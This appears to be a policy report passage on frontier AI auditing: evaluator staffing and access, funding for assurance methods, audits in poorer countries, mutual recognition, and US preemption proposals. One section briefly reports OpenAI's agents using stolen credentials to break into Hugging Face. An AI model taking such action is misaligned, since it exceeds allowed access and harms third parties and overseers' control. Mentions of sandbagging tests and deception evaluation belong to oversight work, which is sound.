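The specialist workforce is tiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that, at the end of 2025, a few hundred people worked full-time on independently evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by models, had about 15 to 20. Other specialist organisations include SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and Transluce, which emphasises tests of a model's internal workings. By comparison, the whole British AI assurance sector employs about 12,500 people, including developers' own assurance staff.

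Government institutes are larger, but their resources vary. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in public funding, while its American counterpart, CAISI, had far less. Private evaluators depend on philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. An evaluator funded by donors can publish a result that a developer dislikes without losing its income, but the developer may still deny it access to the next model.

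Most evaluators have the same access as the public, sending prompts to a model and studying its answers. A few get access before release, though rarely more than a few weeks before, and sometimes they have only days to test. Deeper pilots by METR, Apollo Research and the two state institutes have between them included some of a model's written reasoning, versions with weaker safeguards and limited internal documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* identifies only one staff interview and no outside assessment of a developer's safety culture, even though staff under pressure to meet a release date may narrow or rush their tests.

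Evaluators with good access still face practical problems. A developer may limit how many prompts they can send, update the model halfway through the tests, or substitute a weaker version at busy times without telling them. Developers often refuse to promise not to train on an evaluator's questions. If a future model has learned the answers, a high score is weak evidence of how it will behave with new questions.

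Coverage also varied by company. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. The paper reported no known outside testing of Chinese models before release. American coverage has improved since CAISI signed agreements with more developers in May 2026.

Evaluators have begun to set shared terms. Eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Under its first standard, payment must not depend on results, and evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and be free to choose their own methods. An evaluator that is alone in insisting on these terms can lose a contract to one that doesn't, so the standard will be more useful if most evaluators adopt it.

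### What depends on the developer's goodwill

OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Their contacts with outsiders are part of the dispute over the dismissals.

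OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for a breach of trust, and that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denies firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. It has not publicly specified what information was involved.

The researchers give a different account, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say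 Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and they urge OpenAI to keep its promise to allow third-party safety monitors inside the company.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict what staff tell outsiders, especially about security weaknesses, and well-meaning staff can break a reasonable rule. The dispute also does not show that OpenAI obstructed METR's investigation.

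In both accounts, however, OpenAI chose to invite METR, decided which information was sensitive and judged whether its employees had followed the rules. An evaluator relies on staff to explain documents and point out what is missing. If staff fear losing their jobs for answering frankly, they may say less, and the evaluator may never know. This matters more at the higher assurance levels, because auditors at level 2 need interviews across several departments and those at level 3 must be able to question anyone relevant.

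Agreeing the rules in advance would solve part of the problem. A contract between developer and evaluator could name the staff who may speak freely, specify the material they must not share, and send disputes to an arbitrator. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes protected channels for whistleblowers, and says an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason.

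These arrangements would protect the flow of evidence, but evaluators would still need others to act on their findings. METR can publish a report but cannot order OpenAI to change its test environment. Laws that require developers to hire auditors and open their files to them could make oversight less dependent on developers' goodwill, although even the Illinois law lets the developer choose its auditor.

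### Who pays for new methods?

DSIT found in 2025 that market incentives to invest in new assurance methods were "currently weak". Outside firms also know too little about how developers build their systems to design good tests for them. Copying further weakens the incentive to invest, because a firm that invents a better test for sandbagging pays the whole cost, while competitors can copy a published method. If the firm keeps the method secret to protect its investment, other experts can't check whether it works.

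The British government responded with an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, aimed at the risks of highly capable systems. DSIT planned to open it to applications in spring 2026. On 10 March, a minister still described the government as "establishing" the fund, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By late July, the OECD's policy database entry, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), listed it as active, with a focus on eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy. One named project is a Centre for AI Measurement, which the National Physical Laboratory will lead, according to BMTA's *AI measurement*.

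The laboratory is a sensible choice if the aim is methods that every assessor can use, because it already tests facial recognition for the police and does not need to keep its techniques from competitors. But neither the OECD's entry nor BMTA's announcement gives the centre's budget, and it is unclear how much of the £11 million has reached anyone developing tests for frontier models.

The whole fund equals two months of the AI Security Institute's budget, but it is much bigger than the government's previous effort, the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That challenge gave four teams a total of just over £500,000 for ways to audit bias.

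Larger sums may come from the Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million to support promising companies, according to a second minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026). Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* lists "trust, integrity and assurance" among the associated fund's five priorities, but the fund also covers computing, new AI laboratories, health and scientific discovery. Start-up investors also tend to prefer products with many potential customers, and level 4 audits have very few.

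### Countries without an assurance industry

Most countries have far less to build on than the UK. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. In sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia and the Caribbean, it found no fully published audit of a system in use. Other researchers had documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Almost all ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, and almost all the bodies that accredit them, are in richer countries.

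One of the few audits shows the kind of problem this leaves undiscovered. In 2019 and 2020, Eticas, the auditing organisation behind the study, examined a Latin American government's system for identifying children at risk. The model scored 0.94 for ranking children by risk, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. But at the risk level that triggered an alert, it flagged only 73% of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families.

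About three in every 1,000 children are separated, and the system raised alerts for the 5% with the highest scores. In a group of 100,000, it would flag 5,000 children, including 219 of the 300 whom the authorities later separated. It would miss the other 81, and about 96% of its alerts would concern children who were never separated, though some of them might still need help. The audit also found that the developers had chosen separation as the target because it was the easiest outcome to predict, rather than the closest to the harm they wanted to prevent. Checking whether a headline score measures the right thing is just as important for frontier models, so this skill carries over well.

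The commissioning bodies never published the report, and the auditors do not know whether anyone adopted their recommendations. Other attempts to examine systems failed earlier or needed a court order. In India, Amnesty International tried to audit Telangana state's system for matching people's records but could not get access. In Buenos Aires, campaigners challenged a facial recognition system under the constitution, and the court ordered technical examinations. These showed that the authorities had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives, although the law allowed searches only for people on that list.

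Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of funding more than a lack of ability. They argue that skills develop where someone pays for them, and they want development banks and charities to require independent evaluation of the systems they finance. Their best evidence is 13 lighter assessments in Africa, Asia and the Pacific. A German development programme paid for these, and the developers shared code, data and documents. Galdon Clavell and Magaard have an interest in this remedy because Eticas did much of the work they describe and would be well placed to do more. Their count also omits unpublished audits, including two of their own, so it understates how much auditing there is.

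Frontier audits would help poorer countries only indirectly. A farming chatbot in Kenya would be safer if it were built on a better audited model, but the audit could not show whether the chatbot's advice was right for local crops or who would correct it. The state institutes that test frontier models do not monitor such systems after release. Richer countries have other regulators and assessors for that work, but many poorer countries have neither.

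### Does the market train experts or use them up?

The hopeful view is that commercial demand pays for a large workforce, some of whom later move into the harder work of frontier evaluation. This is plausible because if 1% of the people in the British AI assurance sector moved, they would number about 125, more than METR and Apollo Research together employed at the end of 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects large accountancy firms, specialist evaluators and academics to form joint teams. In such a team, an accountant could manage the evidence and conflicts of interest while a biologist designed the tests.

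The pessimistic view is that few people can do the hardest work, and the market may pay them to do something easier. DSIT reports that assurance firms, especially small ones, already struggle to attract and keep skilled staff. New audit duties could make the shortage worse. An expert in deception by models might spend months confirming that a developer had followed its framework because a law or contract required it. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that if demand grows faster than the supply of good auditors, some will cut corners.

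Commercial assurance firms could either add to or reduce the staff of frontier evaluators. Suppose, as an invented example, that these firms train 300 people a year and 2% of them, or six people, later join frontier evaluators. If the firms also hire ten people a year away from the evaluators, the evaluators lose four people a year overall. They would break even if 3.3% of the trainees joined them. They might need more than that, because a new recruit cannot immediately replace someone who has spent five years testing frontier models.

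Someone who leaves METR for an accountancy firm might otherwise have gone to OpenAI. In that case, the assurance market has not reduced the supply of independent experts and may even have kept one who would have left. Developers compete for the same people and often give employees shares, which can later make it hard for them to audit their former employer.

The hopeful view is stronger for attack testing, project management and evidence handling, which commercial firms practise every week. It is weaker for research into hidden abilities or the inner workings of models, because few ordinary clients ask for either. There is no good evidence yet of experts moving in large numbers in either direction. These figures would help to decide between the two views:

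| Figure | If the market builds capacity | If it drains capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Previous jobs of frontier evaluators' new staff | A growing share come from commercial assurance | Almost none do |
| Next jobs of staff who leave | Few go to firms that mainly check documents | Many do |
| Time that technical experts spend testing models | Steady or rising as contracts grow | Falling as paperwork grows |
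| Spending on new methods | Rises with revenue, and firms publish results | Stays flat while sales grow |
| Time taken to fill technical posts at evaluators | Falls as more people gain experience | Rises when a new audit duty begins |

The first external audits under the White House accord are an early chance to collect data on oversight capacity. Evaluators and state institutes could record their staff numbers, vacancies and departures now, before the large contracts start, and again each year. The audited companies could publish how many hours their auditors spent testing models and how many they spent reading policies.

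## Could one assessment count in several jurisdictions?

One assessment could count in several jurisdictions if the authorities in each agreed to accept it, but few have done so for AI. A company can already show one ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to customers around the world, though the certificate does not prove that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Regulators of security products and medical devices use each other's assessments, within limits. In the US, members of Congress have proposed a single federal rule for frontier models. Some researchers want governments to license private regulators, which could then work in several countries.

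### What a regulator can agree to accept

A vendor that publishes a crosswalk claims that two rules have similar requirements. Even if the claim is correct, a regulator can ignore it. Recognition is a regulator's decision to accept an assessment done under another authority, so that the company does not have to repeat it.

Suppose the EU agreed to accept American assessors of biometric systems. An assessor in Chicago could check a system against the AI Act, and the vendor could then sell it in Germany. The vendor might save time and money, but its system would still have to meet EU law. If the EU also accepted American rules as good enough, the assessor could check the system against those rules instead. Governments are less willing to agree to this because it lets another country decide what is safe for their citizens.

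The AI Act provides for foreign assessors, but not for assessments made under foreign rules. The assessors must meet the requirements for notified bodies or equivalent ones, and the EU must have an agreement with their country. Such agreements can take decades to put into practice. The EU and the US signed one in 1998 that covered six sectors. The part on medical devices never fully took effect, and the two sides did not finish recognising each other's inspections of factories for human medicines until 2019.

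### The chain behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Suppose the vendor of the bank's hiring software wants a certificate that customers in several countries will trust.

1. The vendor sets up a system for managing AI. It decides which products and offices to include, assesses the risks, chooses controls and explains why it left out any of those the standard lists.
2. A certification body reviews the vendor's documents, then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year.
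3. The certification body follows ISO/IEC 42006, which came out in July 2025. This standard adds to the general rules for certifiers, for example on what auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take.
4. A national accreditor, such as UKAS in the UK or ANAB in the US, checks the certification body, partly by watching its auditors at work.
5. Accreditors from different countries evaluate one another, and those that pass agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. The International Accreditation Forum ran this arrangement until January 2026, when it became part of a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation.

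A customer in Germany can therefore trust an American certifier without investigating it. The customer should still check that the certifier's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, because firms with no accreditation can also sell certificates. Most of the chain consists of checks on the organizations doing the assessing, and only the second step examines the vendor. Nobody has to test whether the software ranks applicants fairly.

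The certificate has no special legal effect under the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard. The European standard on quality management is a separate document with a different purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company decide which risks matter to it, including risks to its own business, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The vendor's staff can reuse its records when they carry out the conformity assessment, but they must still check each of the Act's requirements.

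Other governments could give an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate more weight. Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation can defend itself partly by showing that it complies with a recognised risk management framework. The certificate might help show this, although a court would decide how much.

### Two older arrangements

The Common Criteria arrangement lets countries recognise each other's security certificates for IT products, and the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) lets several regulators use one audit of a manufacturer. The table compares both with AI management certificates.

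| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Common Criteria | MDSAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Standard published in December 2023 | Arrangement began in 1998; current rules date from 2014 | Pilot began in 2014; full operation in 2017 |
| Members | National accreditors | Government bodies from more than 30 countries | Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US |
| What members accept | Each other's accreditation of certifiers | Each other's product certificates, up to a limit | Reports from approved auditing organisations |
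| What each country still decides | Whether the certificate has any legal effect | Whether to require a certificate, and whether to accept higher levels | Whether to approve a product, and how to respond to faults |

Common Criteria evaluations have seven levels, which describe how thoroughly a laboratory examined the product rather than how secure it is. Member countries originally accepted each other's certificates up to level 4. Since 2014 they have generally accepted them only up to level 2, unless the laboratory used requirements that members had developed together for that type of product. Thorough evaluations depend heavily on the evaluator's judgement, and members wanted results that another laboratory could reproduce.

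A smaller group of European countries went further, accepting certificates up to level 4 in general and up to level 7 for smart cards and some similar hardware. Having fewer members and more shared expertise probably made it easier for them to trust each other's work. The EU has been replacing that arrangement with its own scheme since February 2025.

The evidence on quality is mixed. In 2006, the US Government Accountability Office found that the American programme lacked performance measures, so it was hard to tell whether evaluations made products safer. In 2017, researchers led by a Czech team found that a widely used Infineon software library generated weak encryption keys, even though chips with the library had passed Common Criteria evaluations at high levels. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, as well as products in other countries.

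Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), regulators share an audit but can reach different conclusions from it. The auditor checks the manufacturer against ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for medical devices, and any extra requirements of the member countries where the manufacturer sells. The auditor grades each fault from 1 to 5 and must quickly tell the regulators about the most serious ones. The American regulator accepts the audit in place of its routine inspections but can still inspect a factory when it suspects a problem. Canada has required the audit for most devices since 2019.

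The EU is only an observer in the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), but its notified bodies may take MDSAP reports into account when they plan their own checks. A regulator can therefore use evidence from another regime's audit before it is ready to accept the audit's result. MDSAP's members judged their pilot a success, but they did not measure whether the programme made patients safer. The programme can be expensive for a small manufacturer that sells in only one member country, because the manufacturer pays for an international audit that replaces few others.

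### Mutual recognition for AI

An AI version of MDSAP could help the vendor of the hiring software. Suppose four regimes each require a $40,000 audit, of which $25,000 pays for work they all need, such as checking the vendor's records and test data. Four separate audits would cost $160,000, while one audit with four local supplements would cost $25,000 + 4 × $15,000 = $85,000. Adding a small regime would cost $15,000 instead of $40,000, so a vendor could afford to meet local requirements that might otherwise keep it out of that market. This form of recognition could therefore raise the shared core, because each regime keeps its own questions and they cost less to ask.

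If regimes accepted each other's results, the requirements they share could weaken, because a vendor would have its product assessed where the rules were easiest and then sell it everywhere. To prevent this, the regimes would have to agree on a minimum standard and check each other's assessors, as Common Criteria members do.

Governments would find it harder to agree on AI than on medical devices. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that there is little agreement on the key risks of AI or how they might arise. Governments might, for example, accept an outside laboratory's standard tests of a frontier model but insist on their own inspectors for a deeper audit involving secret material. The Common Criteria arrangement has a similar limit.

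The savings also have to be weighed against the harm a mistake could cause. Suppose three regimes each check a frontier model for a dangerous fault, and each assessment costs $1 million and misses such a fault 10% of the time.

- If the regimes accept one assessment, the developer saves $2 million, and a fault gets through 10% of the time.
- If they do three independent assessments, a fault gets through 0.1% of the time, provided that one warning is enough to make the developer fix the model everywhere.

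If 5% of models have such a fault, the two extra assessments are worth their cost when an undetected fault would cause more than about $400 million in damage. That is well below the $1 billion that counts as a catastrophe under the Illinois law. A fault in one company's hiring software would rarely cause that much damage, so a single assessment would usually make sense.

Real assessors share methods and blind spots. If half of the misses came from a blind spot common to all three assessors, they would still all miss a fault about 5% of the time, and the damage needed to justify the extra assessments would rise to about $800 million. Repeating an assessment is most useful when the second assessor does something different from the first.

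### One federal rule

A federal law could preempt, or replace, state rules on AI. The White House (2026) asked Congress in March for one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones", and said that states should not regulate AI development. Its proposal would let states keep general laws, such as those on fraud and consumer protection.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would ban some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would block any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would leave in place general laws and laws that apply after a developer releases a model, including rules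 on how people use it.

The draft would therefore do little for the hiring vendor. New York City's bias audit and the Colorado and Illinois employment rules regulate the use of AI, so they would probably remain in force. The state laws on frontier models are more likely to be preempted, but they are already very similar. Preemption would save most companies little, because it would mainly remove the rules that differ least.

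The draft bill's effect on Illinois's audit law is disputed. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would not override that law. That claim is hard to reconcile with the draft's text, because Illinois regulates how developers manage risk before they release a model. Some of the Illinois duties that apply after release might survive.

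For frontier models, the draft's audits would be stricter than those in Illinois. Every six months, a federally licensed organisation would check whether a large developer had followed its safety framework and whether the framework was adequate. The auditor would therefore have to judge whether the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities were sensible, which the Illinois law does not require. The auditor could demand access to staff and systems as well as documents. However, its reports would go to CAISI, the federal testing centre, and would be exempt from freedom of information requests, while Illinois requires developers to publish a redacted copy.

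The draft's timing is a weakness. If it had become law on 1 March 2027, the ban on state laws would have started immediately, but developers would have had until March 2028 to publish federal frameworks and hire auditors. The audit rules and the ban would both have expired in March 2030, after about four audits. An assessor might hesitate to build a business on such a short-lived requirement.

Supporters of federal rules disagree about how much state law to give up in exchange. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but judged it harmful overall because of its sweeping preemption. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

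The sponsors moved the frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reports. It would also let a federal official temporarily restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

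Congress had not passed any of these proposals by late November. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to House committees in July. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators were working on another draft that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Bills not passed by early January expire with the current Congress, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

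The next version may preempt fewer state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan called on 19 November for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats will control the House from January, which improves the proposal's chances there.

A federal ceiling would lower the shared core wherever states had required more, while a floor could only raise it. But a floor would be harder to apply, because someone would have to decide which law is more protective. It is unclear, for example, whether an annual audit that the public can read protects people better than a deeper one every six months that only officials see.

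If Congress set the computing threshold for frontier models too high, a federal ceiling would prevent states from setting a lower one, while a floor would allow it. In either case, the EU's lower threshold would still apply to models sold there.

### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies, including Anthropic, would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and governments would revoke the licences of those that failed to achieve the required outcomes.

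A private regulator could hold licences from several governments. Suppose three countries each set a limit on serious injuries from self-driving cars and license the same regulator. It could use the same tests and monitoring in all three, as long as the cars it oversees meet the strictest limit. The governments would not have to agree on methods, or even on the limit. The common standard would rise if at least one large country set a demanding target and companies preferred to follow one set of practices everywhere.

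This depends on governments being able to measure outcomes. If one regulator's clients have 9 serious crashes in 100 million miles and another's have 25, officials have reason to investigate the second. Catastrophes from frontier models are too rare for such a comparison. Ten developers could go years without one even if their regulators were careless, and the most lenient regulator would attract the most clients. The system would then have the same problem as Gujarat's old audit system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors.

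The Great American AI Act draft would try a version of this idea by letting private organisations propose their own methods and having CAISI license those whose methods it found adequate. CAISI would have to revoke a licence if the methods became obsolete or if models that had passed proved too dangerous. The required outcome is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which two honest assessors could judge quite differently.

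The draft would also protect licensed organisations from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person could sue only over wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. This might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, since a single lawsuit could bankrupt them. But losing the licence would then be the main penalty for careless work, so CAISI would have to supervise closely.

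With several private regulators, a mistake by one would affect only its own clients, while a mistake by the government in setting the required outcome would affect everyone. But there are few large frontier developers, and most of them might choose the same regulator.

### The case for keeping differences

Governments can learn from one another's rules only if those rules differ. From New York City's bias audit law, they can learn that a narrow definition and weak enforcement result in few published audits. If the whole country had adopted the city's rule at once, the mistake would have been larger and other governments would have learned less from it.

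There is some evidence that American states adjust their AI bills. Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, that after governors vetoed or derailed broad bills, lawmakers returned with more targeted ones. But lawmakers may only have learned what governors would sign. Colorado repealed its first AI law before it took effect, so nobody found out whether its impact assessments would have reduced discrimination.

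Frontier models are a poor subject for experiments with different state rules. If Illinois requires an audit and California does not, both states still get the same models from the same companies, so comparing their accidents would reveal little about the audit. Hiring software is a better subject, because employers in different cities can use it under different rules. The argument for letting rules differ is therefore stronger for rules on how people use AI than for rules on how developers build it, although different audits of the same model can still catch different faults.

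Jurisdictions could also use the same measurements but keep their own limits. New York and London could both require vendors to calculate how often their software shortlists applicants from each group. One city might only publish the result, while the other bans software with a large unexplained gap between groups. Vendors would pay for one calculation, and researchers could compare the two policies.
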